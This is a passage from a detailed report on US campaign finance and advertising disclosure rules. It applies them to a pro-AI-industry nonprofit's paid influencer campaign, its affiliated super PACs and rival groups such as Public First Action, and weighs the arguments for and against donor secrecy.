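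A federal judge struck down the regulation in 2018, and an appeals court agreed in 2020. The courts held that the underlying statute is broader and requires a nonprofit that makes independent expenditures to name everyone who gave it more than $200 to influence federal elections, whether or not the donor had a specific ad in mind.

The ruling leaves two large gaps. It does not cover donors who gave to support a group's general work or issue campaigns, and a donor's purpose is hard to prove. It also applies only when the nonprofit buys the ads itself, so it would not cover a gift from Build American AI to Leading the Future. However, the law prohibits giving in someone else's name, so a donor could not legally use Build American AI just to pass along a particular gift.

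Enforcement is also slow. Campaign Legal Center (2021) filed a complaint accusing Big Tent Project, a nonprofit, of hiding the donors behind its election ads. The group had registered in Delaware the day after Bernie Sanders won the 2020 New Hampshire primary, and Campaign Legal Center noted that there was no record of it filing a Form 990.

### Why the China videos fall outside these rules

These rules don't cover issue advertising because they apply only to spending related to candidates. Since the 1970s, the Supreme Court has let Congress require disclosure of spending that expressly supports or opposes a candidate, but it has been warier of rules that cover general political discussion. In practice, the distinction often depends on a few phrases. NOTUS lists "vote for", "elect", "defeat" and "reject" among the words that a nonprofit must avoid, and says that a group that avoids them only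 has to file an annual disclosure with the IRS.

Congress added another category in 2002, the "electioneering communication", which doesn't have to use those words. It covers television and radio ads that name a federal candidate and reach that candidate's voters within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. It doesn't cover videos on TikTok or Instagram.

Suppose a creator posts a video saying that America must beat China in AI. The table applies each test to it.

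| Test | What the test covers | Result for the video |
|---|---|---|
| Independent expenditure | Expressly supporting or opposing a federal candidate | Not covered, because it names no candidate |
| Electioneering communication | Naming a federal candidate on television or radio shortly before an election | Not covered, because it names no candidate and is online |
| Political committee status | Groups whose major purpose is electing candidates | Counts as issue work, which makes the group less likely to qualify |
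| Tax limit on election work | Helping or harming a candidate | Does not count towards the limit |
| Federal lobbying report | Paid lobbyists' contacts with officials | Not covered, because it addresses the public |

The result would be the same if the video ran the day before an election, or if Build American AI paid for a thousand such videos. Separate rules on paid endorsements determine whether the creator had to name the sponsor.

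Naming a candidate would change the result. American Mission's ad for the Texas Republican Chris Gober also mentioned defeating China, but American Mission had to report the ad to the FEC because it supported a candidate. Build American AI asked viewers of one sign-up ad to "support President Trump's call for a national standard", Transformer reported, but naming Trump didn't trigger the same requirement because he was not on the ballot in 2026.

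The tax test is less predictable. The IRS looks at all the circumstances, including timing and audience, and can treat an ad as election work even if it never says "vote". A China video that praised Gober's record and appeared only in his district just before the primary might count. The sample lines that Build American AI gave creators mentioned no politician, so they are very unlikely to count.

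### Lobbying reports

Organisations that employ lobbyists, and the firms they hire, must file quarterly reports with Congress listing the issues they worked on and roughly what they spent. Leamer's White House visit about a national AI framework could count as lobbying, but one visit would not make him a lobbyist under the law, which also considers how much of his time he spends on such work.

These reports can occasionally identify a funder. A filer must name any outside organisation that pays more than $5,000 a quarter towards the lobbying and takes an active part in planning or directing it, but not one that only gives money. If Build American AI has registered, these are the only routine disclosures that could name a corporate backer of its policy work.

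The reports cover much less of the group's public campaign. A message that urges the public to contact Congress is not itself a lobbying contact, so the nonprofit could spend millions recruiting the supporters Axios described and report only what it paid its lobbyists.

### Broadcasters' files and advertising libraries

Television and radio stations must keep a public file on political ads, including ads about national legislation. For each ad, the file should list the sponsor, the price, the times it ran and the sponsor's chief officers or directors. Stations that ran any television ads from Build American AI's preemption campaign should therefore have records of them well before the nonprofit's first Form 990. Those files could show who sits on its board and how much of the planned $10 million it spent on television, but not who its donors are.

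Journalists have used the advertising libraries run by Google and Meta more than any other records. Koltai used Google's library to study more than 300 online video campaigns for and against candidates. Transformer's estimate of spending on the sign-up ads also came from these libraries, and it remains the best public evidence of any spending by Build American AI. The libraries don't cover the group's payments to influencers.

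### Super PACs can hide their suppliers

Two of the network's super PACs, American Mission and Think Big, report their donors clearly, but Campaign Legal Center (2026) alleges in a complaint to the FEC that they conceal the firms they pay. The complaint is also against their treasurers, who are legally responsible for the PACs' reports. Think Big's treasurer is Josh Vlasto.

| | Think Big | American Mission |
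|---|---|---|
| Total spending in the complaint | $6,715,802 | $4,366,188 |
| Main payee | Lantern Production Consultants LLC | Summit Ridge Media Group LLC |
| Share paid to it | 96.8% | 94.4% |
| Payee formed | Delaware, 30 October 2025 | Delaware, 30 October 2025 |
| Payee's address | A mailbox shop in Sparks, Nevada | A mail center in Reno, Nevada |

The complaint gives two amounts for Summit Ridge, $4,152,882 and $4,123,003. The 94.4% figure matches the lower amount, and the higher amount would give 95.1%.

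Neither company has a website or, according to the complaint, any known client outside the network. Yet Think Big reported paying Lantern for polling, television and digital ads, direct mail, text messages and several kinds of consulting. American Mission also paid Summit Ridge for "banking fees". A company only weeks old is unlikely to do all of this itself, so other firms probably did most of the work.

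Using subcontractors is legal, and a committee doesn't always have to list them. In a 1983 opinion about Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, the FEC said that a committee could report only its main vendor. The vendor in that case was separate from the campaign, negotiated with it at arm's length and expected to have other clients. Campaign Legal Center argues that Lantern and Summit Ridge fail these tests.

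The FEC has acted against such arrangements before. Woody Jenkins, a 1996 Senate candidate in Louisiana, admitted sending payments through a media firm to hide his campaign's use of a company linked to the white supremacist David Duke. Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign used a vendor to hide payments to an Iowa state senator who supported her.

The evidence in those cases was stronger because investigators knew who was being hidden. Campaign Legal Center can't name any of the firms behind Lantern and Summit Ridge, and it acknowledges that the public record doesn't show whether either company has its own officers or employees. Its case rests on the matching dates, the mailboxes and the lack of other clients. These facts justify an investigation but don't yet prove a violation.

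The motive is also uncertain. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests that suppliers may have wanted to avoid publicity for working against AI regulation. It adds that political firms usually serve one party and may not want clients to see them working for a network that backs both. The second explanation seems more convincing because this network's Democratic and Republican ads contradict each other.

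*AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that the super PACs deny wrongdoing and say they comply with campaign finance law. The practice apparently continued. The complaint listed a little over $10.5 million in payments to the two companies, while The Intercept's total for new Delaware corporations had passed $30 million by late October.

The accusation was still an allegation when Bot Mutiny summarised The Intercept's findings on 29 October. The FEC must keep a complaint confidential until it closes the case, so its silence is weak evidence about the outcome. Opening an investigation takes four votes on the six-member commission, and recent history does not favour Campaign Legal Center. In 2022 three commissioners voted to dismiss its complaint about Donald Trump's 2020 campaign, which Campaign Legal Center (2022) accused of hiding the recipients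 of hundreds of millions of dollars. In their view, a committee must disclose whom its vendor pays only when the vendor is "merely a conduit". The resulting lawsuit was still before an appeals court when the group filed its complaint about the AI super PACs.

The complaint also helps locate the roughly $20 million that the network claimed to hold outside its federal super PACs in January 2026. Florida's records showed that American Mission Florida's only contributor up to 30 April was Leading the Future, which made its first payment in March. The Florida committee therefore held none of that money in January, which makes it more likely that Build American AI did.

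Super PACs can also legally delay the disclosure of their donors by timing their activity. Campaign Legal Center describes how Lead Left PAC did this to keep its donors hidden until after the primaries in which it was spending. Building the Future's late start had the same effect in South Carolina, whether or not anyone planned it.

### What becomes public, and when

The dates for Build American AI's returns assume that it uses the calendar year.

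| Information | Status | Where and when |
|---|---|---|
| Donors to Leading the Future, Think Big and American Mission | Public | Regular FEC reports |
| Election ads bought by Build American AI, if any | Public | FEC reports, usually within 48 hours for large sums |
| Cost and reach of its ads on Google and Meta | Public, often as ranges | The companies' advertising libraries |
| Its television ads about legislation | Public | Files at each station |
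| Its direct lobbying, if it has registered | Public | Quarterly reports to Congress |
| Building the Future's first donors | Public but late | FEC report due 3 December 2026, a month after the election |
| Build American AI's income, directors and gift sizes for 2025 | Public but late | Form 990, due by 16 November 2026 with an extension |
| The same for 2026, and SM4 if it was among the five best-paid contractors | Public but late | Form 990, due by 15 November 2027 with an extension |
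| Firms paid through Lantern and Summit Ridge | Not public unless the FEC or a court forces disclosure | None |
| Names of donors to Build American AI's issue work | Never public unless someone reveals them | The nonprofit's own records |
| Payments to individual creators | Never public unless someone reveals them | The agency's and creators' own records |

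## Did the influencers have to say who was paying?

Federal law probably didn't require the influencers to say who was paying them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, normally expects paid creators to make their sponsor clear, but it says it has no authority over political ads. The FEC requires sponsors' names on some political ads, but not on posts that creators are paid to publish.

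To compare the rules, suppose a creator accepts $5,000 through SM4, says in a TikTok video that America must beat China in AI, and labels the video "ad" without naming Build American AI.

### Would the video count as an endorsement?

The FTC's current *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (eCFR, 2023), known as the Endorsement Guides, explain how the ban on deceptive advertising applies to paid recommendations. They define an endorsement as a promotional message for a product that consumers are likely to take as the speaker's own opinion and not just the advertiser's. The message is still an endorsement if the speaker and the advertiser hold the same opinion.

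The video seems to fit this definition. "Product" includes companies and whole industries, so praise for American AI can count even if the creator names no AI company. Attacks on a competitor can also be deceptive. FTC staff say in an FAQ that a skin care influencer with a brand deal must disclose the deal when criticising a rival brand. A creator whose sponsor promotes American AI is in a similar position when warning viewers about Chinese AI.

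Endorsers must disclose a "material connection" to the advertiser, which is one that a significant minority of viewers wouldn't expect and that would affect how they judge the message. A $5,000 payment easily meets that test. People who follow a creator for family routines have little reason to expect that an advocacy group is paying for her views on China.

### Is the word "ad" enough?

For an ordinary product, labeling a post as an ad is often enough, because viewers can usually see which brand is paying, as in a sneaker ad. According to *What's Different About the FTC's New Endorsement Q&As?*, which covers an older version of the staff answers, the FTC thought that starting a tweet with "Ad" or "#ad" would likely be effective.

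A "Sponsored" label doesn't always make clear who paid. *Is "Ad" Still Enough?*, an article by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, describes posts showing Cariuma sneakers on the social media accounts of publications including Travel + Leisure and US Weekly. The posts were labeled "Sponsored", but the National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's self-regulatory body, found it unclear whether the publishers or Cariuma had sponsored them. It recommended that the posts clearly disclose Cariuma's involvement. The article adds that the FTC's staff answers also suggest identifying the sponsor when its identity would matter to viewers.

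The China video gives viewers far fewer clues about its sponsor than the sneaker posts did. They might guess that the sponsor was an AI company, a government agency or a campaign group, and they might reasonably trust each to a different degree. If the Guides applied, the label "ad" alone would therefore probably not be enough.

Naming SM4 wouldn't solve the problem. LexBlog summarises FTC guidance about a YouTube network that pays reviewers on behalf of a video game company. The reviewers must name the game company, because it is the one that benefits from good reviews. By the same reasoning, the creator should name Build American AI. The guidance doesn't require naming a sponsor's own funders.

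A spoken endorsement should have a spoken disclosure, and one that is both spoken and visual should have both kinds. Megan Linke praised American AI in a voice-over, according to the Wired excerpt published by The Tech Oversight Project, so a written label alone would not meet that standard. A platform's built-in disclosure tool can also be inadequate, for example if its label is small, pale and on screen for only five seconds.

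Naming the sponsor wouldn't make a false statement acceptable. The FTC allows creators to publish text that an advertiser has written if it reflects their honest opinions and experiences. A creator who used the sample line "I just learned" without having recently learned anything about China would have a problem under the FTC's Endorsement Guides, apart from any failure to disclose the sponsor. It isn't known whether any creator published that line.

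### Do the Guides apply to political messages?

The Guides apply to the video only if the FTC has authority over it. FTC staff, answering whether the Guides cover political advertisements, write that "The FTC doesn't have jurisdiction over political advertisements." They don't explain what counts as a political advertisement.

Build American AI has a good argument that its posts were political. It campaigns for a national AI law, and the message that America must win a race with China supports that campaign. But the sample lines mention no law or politician, and the network's main donors stand to profit from the industry the posts praise. The FTC would probably still accept the argument that the posts were political, since the nonprofit was selling nothing.

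The first-phase posts are harder to classify than the China message. Linke's remark about staying organised sounds like a product recommendation. The Guides would almost certainly have applied if OpenAI had paid her to say that about ChatGPT, but they may not have applied here because the client was an advocacy group. Viewers who don't know the sponsor can't tell which rules cover the post.

The FTC's authority over nonprofits is also limited. The law generally covers organisations that operate for their own or their members' profit, which leaves out many advocacy groups but can include trade associations. According to the FTC staff's answers, someone paid by a trade association to promote its conference is an endorser and must disclose the connection.

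SM4 and the creators couldn't rely on Build American AI's nonprofit status, because they were paid for the work. Under the Guides, an advertising agency may be liable if it hires and directs endorsers who fail to make the necessary disclosures. The FTC says it usually focuses enforcement on advertisers, their agencies and public relations firms, although it may act against a creator who ignores warnings. If the FTC had decided the posts were commercial, SM4 would have been a more likely target than Linke or Uche Madson.

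The FTC would still have been unlikely to bring a case. The Guides don't have the force of law, so the FTC would have to show that the posts broke the underlying ban on deception. Tech Policy Press' *If 2024 is the Influencer Election, Where's the FEC?* noted that the FTC had rarely enforced its rule on influencers, though it had recently begun to pursue the food industry and nutrition influencers. This campaign would also be an odd choice for a test case, because it was political and had at least labeled its posts as ads.

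### The FEC's rules for online posts

The FEC calls the statement of who paid for an ad a disclaimer. Its regulation, eCFR's *Communications; advertising; disclaimers*, requires an outside group's disclaimer to give the payer's full name and a street address, phone number or website, and to say that no candidate authorised the ad. In an online video, the disclaimer must stay on screen for at least four seconds without the viewer clicking anything. Such a disclaimer would have told viewers who was paying, which the word "ad" did not.

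The FEC's rule didn't require a disclaimer here. A "public communication" needs one if it comes from a political committee, expressly supports or opposes a candidate, or asks for contributions. Electioneering communications also need one, but the FEC limits these to broadcast, cable and satellite. Build American AI is not known to be a political committee, and the example video neither mentions a candidate nor asks for money.

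The video is also not a public communication. In general, online content counts only if someone pays to place it on another person's website, app or advertising platform, or pays the platform to promote it. In *Technological Modernization* (Federal Register, 2024), the FEC explained that paying an individual to create a post or share it with their own followers does not count. Whether a video needs a disclaimer can therefore depend on who is paid.

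| What happens | FEC disclaimer needed? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Build American AI pays a creator for the China video | No | It isn't a public communication |
| Build American AI also pays TikTok to promote it | No | It is now a public communication, but names no candidate and asks for no contributions |
| Build American AI pays a creator to say "vote against Alex Bores" | No | The payment goes to the creator, not to a platform |
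| Build American AI also pays a platform to promote that post | Yes | It is a public communication opposing a candidate |
| Leading the Future pays a platform to promote the China video | Yes | The rule covers every public communication by a political committee |

As the third row shows, even a super PAC could pay a creator to attack a candidate without putting its name on the post. It would have to report its spending to the FEC, but committees usually pay an agency, so the creator's name may never appear in its reports.

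Campaigns in both parties have used this gap. Campaign Legal Center's *Petition for Rulemaking to Require Disclaimers on Paid Political Communications* (2025) describes a 2022 video in which the reality television star Nicole "Snooki" Polizzi mocked Mehmet Oz, the Republican Senate candidate in Pennsylvania, for having moved from New Jersey. The campaign of Oz's opponent, John Fetterman, had paid for the video, but the video didn't say so. In 2024 the Biden and Harris campaign reported paying nearly $4 million to an influencer marketing agency that doesn't appear to list its creators. The Republican National Committee reported paying $350,000 to a firm that works with conservative influencers.

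Build American AI's reported price was also unremarkable. Priorities USA, a super PAC that supported Harris, expected to pay $5,000 to $15,000 per post. It planned to let creators decide what to disclose about the payment.

### Why did the FEC leave creators out?

The FEC reasoned that creators' followers "have sought out such communications". Opponents of a broader rule had also warned that it might discourage ordinary people from discussing politics online. When the FEC first considered the question in 2006, it accepted the argument that making bloggers disclose payments would be unfair because campaigns already reported them.

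The point about followers is weak because someone who follows a creator for posts about children's sports has not sought out an advocacy group's opinion of China, just as a football fan has not sought out the ads during a game. Social media posts also reach people who don't follow the creator, and the FTC takes those viewers into account when it judges whether a post is misleading.

Campaign Legal Center points out that the FEC's 2006 explanation of public political advertising fits influencers well. The FEC associated such advertising with paying for access to an established audience through a forum that someone else controls, which is more or less what an influencer sells. When the FEC adopted the new rule, commissioners Ellen Weintraub and Shana Broussard said the agency had "missed a golden opportunity" to deal with paid influencers.

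The concern about small creators is more reasonable, but a rule that applied only above a minimum payment could address it. Campaign Legal Center suggested such a threshold in its October 2025 petition, which asked the FEC to cover posts that creators are paid to make or promote.

That change might not have affected the China videos. Under the current regulation, a nonprofit's public communication needs a disclaimer only if it supports or opposes a candidate or asks for contributions. Campaign Legal Center reads the statute more broadly, as covering any "general public political advertising", but the FEC would also have to adopt that interpretation.

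The FEC couldn't have granted the petition anyway. Greenwood (2026) explains in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* that the agency lost its quorum in the spring of 2025, about six months before the petition arrived, and that by December 2026 it had only two of the four members it needs to approve enforcement actions. The backlog has passed 300 cases, and nearly a third are approaching the five-year legal time limit. In October, CBS News reported in *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator* (2026) that the agency could not enforce the law before the midterms.

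The vacancies also help explain why Campaign Legal Center's complaint about Think Big and American Mission has had no public result. On 1 December 2026 a Senate committee advanced two Republican nominees, who would join the two remaining Democrats. All four members would then have to agree before the commission could act.

### TikTok and Instagram's own rules

Platforms can require more disclosure than the law does. Axios' *FEC signals it will not regulate political social media influencers* (2023) reported that most social media platforms required some form of disclosure for paid political posts. But enforcement varied, and political ads could appear even on platforms that banned them.

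Labeling a video "ad" may be enough on a platform that only requires creators to mark paid content, but not on one that also requires the sponsor's name. If a platform bans paid political content, no label is enough. In each case, whether the China video broke the rules would depend partly on whether the platform considered it political, and the same difficulty arises with the FTC. A platform can remove a post or suspend an account, but it can't impose a legal fine.

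There is no public sign that TikTok or Instagram acted against the posts in Build American AI's campaign. On X, Model Republic traced apparently paid posts to Urban Legend. Most were unlabeled, and the AI campaigns ran for more than a year, until 10 November 2026. Although these findings are about X, they suggest that unlabeled political promotion can go on for a long time without being stopped.

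### State rules

States can regulate paid political posts even when the FEC does not. In June 2024 the Texas Ethics Commission voted 7–0 to require social media figures to disclose when someone pays them for political advertising, according to Campaign Legal Center. The vote followed reports that a company run by allies of Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton had secretly recruited influencers to defend him during his impeachment.

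The Texas commission wrote its rule in response to posts about a named official in a political fight. A general warning about Chinese AI is much less like those posts and may not count as political advertising. Even if it does, the creator in the example had already disclosed that the video was paid for, though not who paid.

Madson is based in Virginia, so a Texas rule would be difficult to apply to her post unless the campaign had some other connection to Texas. Creators in other states could face different duties, depending on whether state law covers only candidates and ballot measures or also covers broader policy campaigns.

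### Which duties applied?

| Rules | Did they apply to the video? | Was "ad" enough? |
|---|---|---|
| FTC Endorsement Guides | Probably not, because the message was political | Probably not, if they did apply |
| FEC disclaimer rule | No | The creator needed no label |
| Platform rules | Probably, in some form | Depends on the platform |
| Texas rule | Probably not | Possibly, if it did apply |

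The best case that someone did something wrong rests on the FTC's Guides, but it works only if the posts were commercial. Build American AI could avoid the FTC's rules by describing its posts as political and the FEC's by pointing out that they weren't about an election, and both descriptions can be true. Most policy advertising falls outside both sets of rules in the same way, so the nonprofit didn't need an unusual legal theory.

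No formal complaint, official inquiry or bill about the influencer payments appears to have followed the May 2026 story. Campaign Legal Center filed an FEC complaint that month, but it concerned only the super PACs' suppliers. Critics could have complained to the FTC, but the agency's position on political ads gave them little reason to expect a result.

### What would a full label have told viewers?

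Even a label that met the FEC's standard would have named only Build American AI, not its donors. The name sounds more like a patriotic campaign than an industry group, so viewers who didn't look it up might have learned little from the label.

Journalists and researchers would have gained more, because if every creator had named the sponsor, they could have searched for the posts, counted them and estimated what the campaign cost. Model Republic learned of the group's possible second channel from a single labeled post on X.

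## Is there a good case for donor secrecy, and do opposing groups rely on it too?

Donors have a good case for staying anonymous when publicity would put them in danger. That case doesn't justify leaving a sponsor's name off paid posts, as happened in Build American AI's influencer campaign. The network's main opponent, Public First Action, also keeps most of its donors secret and has passed roughly $15 million from unnamed donors to super PACs.

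### The case for privacy

The case for donor secrecy is that disclosure exposes donors to retaliation, that fear of retaliation stops people from joining or giving, and that the public can judge an argument without knowing who paid for it.

The classic evidence for the first two comes from the civil rights movement. In 1956 Alabama's attorney general sued to expel the NAACP, the country's leading Black civil rights organisation, from the state. A state court ordered it to hand over its records, including the names and addresses of all its Alabama members. The NAACP produced almost all the records but withheld the membership list, and the court fined it $100,000. The U.S. Supreme Court threw out the fine in *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), because members whose names had been disclosed before had lost jobs and faced threats of violence. Alabama objected that private citizens, not the state, would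 be doing the harm. The justices replied that those citizens could act only after the state had forced the disclosure of the names.

The NAACP sought less secrecy than many later groups have. It gave Alabama the names of its directors and officers and claimed protection only for ordinary members. The justices also distinguished the NAACP from paid solicitors, whom a state may require to identify themselves.

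In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), six justices extended the protection to large donors. California had required charities to report their major donors confidentially to its attorney general to help detect fraud. The majority held that such a demand must be "narrowly tailored" to an important government interest, and that California's was not. The state collected lists from tens of thousands of charities but rarely needed them. It had also accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of them online, according to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Strikes Down California Requirement that Charitable Organizations Disclose Major Donors*. The charities that sued showed that they and their supporters had faced bomb threats, stalking and physical violence.

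Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, thought a group should first have to show that disclosure would harm its donors. She objected to giving "donors only too happy to publicize their names" the same protection as NAACP members in the segregated South, as quoted in ABA Journal's *Donor disclosure requirement violates First Amendment rights of association, SCOTUS rules*.

Retaliation can also be organised. Bradley Smith, a former FEC chairman, describes a 2008 example in an article also titled *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*. A group called Accountable America found nearly 10,000 conservative donors through campaign finance reports and wrote to them, threatening to publicise their names if they kept giving. The group openly hoped to stop the contributions.

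The courts have continued to take these fears seriously. In April 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously sided with a network of anti-abortion pregnancy centers that New Jersey had subpoenaed for donor information. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Anti-Abortion Centers in Subpoena Fight* (2026) reported that the state had likely violated the First Amendment. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes a narrower holding, that the subpoena had already injured the nonprofit's right of association, so it could sue in federal court without waiting for a state court to enforce the demand. If a state attorney general subpoenaed Build American AI's donor list, the group could probably do the same.

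The third premise also has a respectable history. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay argued for the US Constitution under the name "Publius", and the pseudonym did not affect the merit of their arguments.

### The case for disclosure

In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court let corporations spend unlimited sums on elections. Eight of the nine justices also upheld the disclosure rules that the nonprofit Citizens United had challenged, which applied to its film attacking Hillary Clinton and to ads for the film. Only Clarence Thomas disagreed, because he thought donors needed anonymity to be safe from retaliation.

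The majority reasoned that disclosure restricts speech less than a ban does, because it stops nobody from speaking, and that it helps voters decide how much weight to give a message. Evidence in an earlier case had shown groups running election ads "while hiding behind dubious and misleading names". Shareholders also need to know when their company pays for political speech before they can object.

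Citizens United argued that disclosure rules should cover only ads that amounted to an appeal for votes. The Supreme Court disagreed, noting that Congress may require lobbyists to register even though it can't ban lobbying. The Court kept an exception for groups that can show a "reasonable probability" that their donors would face threats, harassment or reprisals. Citizens United didn't qualify because it had been naming its donors for years and could not point to a single incident of retaliation.

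This reasoning doesn't extend easily to the China videos. The justices were defending the public's interest in knowing who is speaking about a candidate shortly before an election, and the sample lines for the videos named no candidate. The decision leaves open whether Congress could require a group to name the donors behind ads that discuss only an issue.

### How both arguments apply to the influencer campaign

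Disclosure evidently did not frighten off two of the network's named donors. Leading the Future filed its first list of donors at the end of January 2026, and less than two weeks later Andreessen and Horowitz gave it another $25 million.

The Brockmans, however, withheld their second $25 million after complaints from OpenAI's staff. They also faced a consumer campaign by QuitGPT, whose *Bleeding the Future* asks politicians to refuse the super PAC's money and claims that the group's boycott inspired millions of people to delete ChatGPT. That figure is the campaigners' own, but the pressure was real and supports the premise that publicity can deter giving.

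That pressure was still far milder than what NAACP members faced in Alabama. Customers who leave a company over its president's politics, and employees who object, are expressing opinions of their own. The attack on Sam Altman is a stronger argument for the donors' privacy, because it shows that leading figures in AI face physical danger. Altman was already famous as OpenAI's chief executive, so donor records probably did little to make him a target. But a less well-known donor could reasonably cite the attack when asking for an exemption.

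Donor secrecy can hurt people as well as protect them. QuitGPT's page says that "ChatGPT & Palantir" built the super PAC, and anyone can check the claim against the FEC's list of donors. Build American AI has published no such list, so if OpenAI never gave the nonprofit money, it cannot use a donor list to prove it.

The third premise is the weakest. A viewer can judge the claim that China is catching up in AI without knowing who paid for the video. But the force of the sample line "I just learned" depended on the speaker having reached the view independently. Readers of Publius knew that the name was a pseudonym, while a creator's followers would not have known that a client had supplied the line.

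The privacy argument also applies to donors but not to sponsors. Putting Build American AI's name on every post would have revealed none of its donors. In this respect, the creators resembled the paid solicitors whom the Supreme Court distinguished from NAACP members in 1958.

### Does Public First Action do the same thing?

When Transformer asked Nathan Leamer who funded Build American AI, he criticised Transformer's funders instead. The wider complaint that groups on the other side of the AI debate also use dark money is correct.

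Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safeguards. Its leaders are former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican. Like Leading the Future, it works through a separate super PAC for each party. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and a third, Public First PAC, supports both.

On 12 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it was giving the nonprofit $20 million. It gave another $20 million on 21 July, for a total of $40 million. Anthropic said in the second announcement that neither gift could be used to influence an election for federal, state or local office.

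The first announcement had not mentioned the restriction, and several major news outlets assumed the money would pay for election ads. The restriction became public in the spring, after a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Neither Public First Action nor Anthropic had corrected the misunderstanding, which probably helped the nonprofit because politicians believed it had more money for elections than it did.

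By the end of June, Public First Action had raised more than $80 million, $20 million of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given a quarter of the total. Even if the total included direct gifts to the super PACs, which disclose their donors, more than $50 million probably came from unnamed donors.

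Some of this money went into elections. Transformer calculated in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* that the nonprofit had sent its super PACs at least $5.5 million by the spring. The nonprofit then sent Jobs and Democracy PAC nearly $10 million more in the second quarter. Because of the restriction on Anthropic's gift, all of this must have come from other donors. But the gift may have helped the super PACs indirectly, by paying for the nonprofit's policy work and leaving more of the other donations free for elections.

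| | Build American AI | Public First Action |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly known donor | Leading the Future, $500,000 | Anthropic, $40 million |
| How the gift became public | The super PAC had to report it | Anthropic announced it |
| Funds claimed | About $50 million in cash, August 2026 | More than $80 million raised by June 2026 |
| Recorded payments to super PACs | None | Roughly $15 million by June 2026 |

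Public First Action has a worse record than Leading the Future on disclosing election money. Leading the Future's donors gave directly to the super PAC and appear in its reports, while most of Jobs and Democracy PAC's money came through a nonprofit that does not disclose its donors. Build American AI may have passed money to Building the Future in a similar way in October, but no published record confirms it.

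Some of Public First Action's supporters gave openly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First PAC, Axios reported, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at UC Berkeley who gave $500,000, told Transformer that using a nonprofit to keep other donors anonymous "seems pretty standard". Public First Action said its policy is not to comment on its donors.

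Donor secrecy is particularly awkward for Public First Action because it lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. Its supporters can answer that transparency about AI models protects the public from dangerous technology, while donor transparency guards against corruption. Transformer accepts the distinction but argues that both let outsiders check what powerful organisations are doing. Public First Action also presents itself as fighting "Big Tech", although its only disclosed donor was worth $380 billion by early 2026.

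Anthropic, like Andreessen Horowitz, has a business interest in AI policy. Citation Needed notes that critics think the company favours rules that would benefit it, and Anthropic replies that those rules would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself. Campaign Legal Center, a frequent critic of Leading the Future, puts Anthropic in the same small group of industry donors as Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, makes a broader accusation about organisations that warn of AI's dangers. Readers would want to know about support from a company's allies, even though it isn't the same as secret funding by the company.

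Leading the Future's openness also has limits. Perplexity is a government contractor, and Transformer reports that its $100,000 contribution came through a technically separate entity called Perplex AI.

Public First Action closely resembles Build American AI in its donor secrecy, but the comparison is weaker for the influencer campaign. Transformer criticized Public First Action for where its money comes from, not for paying people to present its message as their own. Even if the two groups were equally secretive, viewers of the China videos would still not know who had paid for them.

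### What did the network copy from crypto?

The network was modeled on the crypto industry's super PAC, Fairshake, and the nonprofit Stand With Crypto. Fairshake and its affiliates made crypto the biggest industry spender in the 2024 general election, according to Transformer. Coinbase, which created Stand With Crypto, was also one of Fairshake's largest donors.

Besides grading candidates, Stand With Crypto set up local chapters and took supporters to the Capitol at least four times. Few of these supporters became effective organisers, but the industry could now talk about "crypto voters" instead of the wishes of a few executives. Reporters who doubted that many such voters existed had to mention Stand With Crypto's numbers as evidence to the contrary.

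Build American AI copied the supporter list and a candidate questionnaire. The list would be even more useful in the AI debate, where voters in both parties resent the influence of billionaires. Leading the Future's leaders later told the news outlet Punchbowl that the list had grown to nearly a million names.

Coinbase was publicly known to have created the nonprofit Stand With Crypto, which had no formal connection to Fairshake. Build American AI is openly connected to its super PAC, but no company has said that it backs the nonprofit.

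### The Chorus programme

Democrats had their own dispute over secretly funded creators in August 2025, when Wired published a story by Taylor Lorenz about the Chorus Creator Incubator Program, which offered Democratic influencers up to $8,000 a month. The money came from the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a large Democratic-aligned nonprofit that doesn't disclose its donors. Chorus had contacted dozens of creators with at least 13 million followers combined, according to the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation's *Dark Money Group Allegedly Bankrolling Democrat Social Media Influencers in Secret*.

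Chorus's contracts required creators to conceal their funding and their participation, according to Sangamon County News' summary of Wired's findings, *Report Reveals Dark Money Group Secretly Funded Liberal Influencers*. If so, Chorus was more secretive in that respect than Build American AI, whose known creators labeled their posts as ads.

Followers of a Democratic political commentator already expect Democratic opinions, though, and may not be very surprised to learn that a Democratic group supports the commentator. Chorus hid a long-term relationship, but its audience knew the speaker's politics. Build American AI put a political message into posts about family life, where few people would expect one.

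### Which reforms would have revealed the donors?

The best-known proposal is the DISCLOSE Act, which Democrats in Congress have introduced repeatedly since 2010 and the Senate has blocked. Recent versions would require groups that spend at least $10,000 on elections to name donors who gave $10,000 or more. They also cover money that one group passes to another for election spending, so the bill would have exposed donors behind Public First Action's payments to its super PACs. It would also have exposed donors behind any support Build American AI gave to Building the Future. A nonprofit could limit disclosure by paying for election work from a separate account, because it would then have to name only that account's donors.

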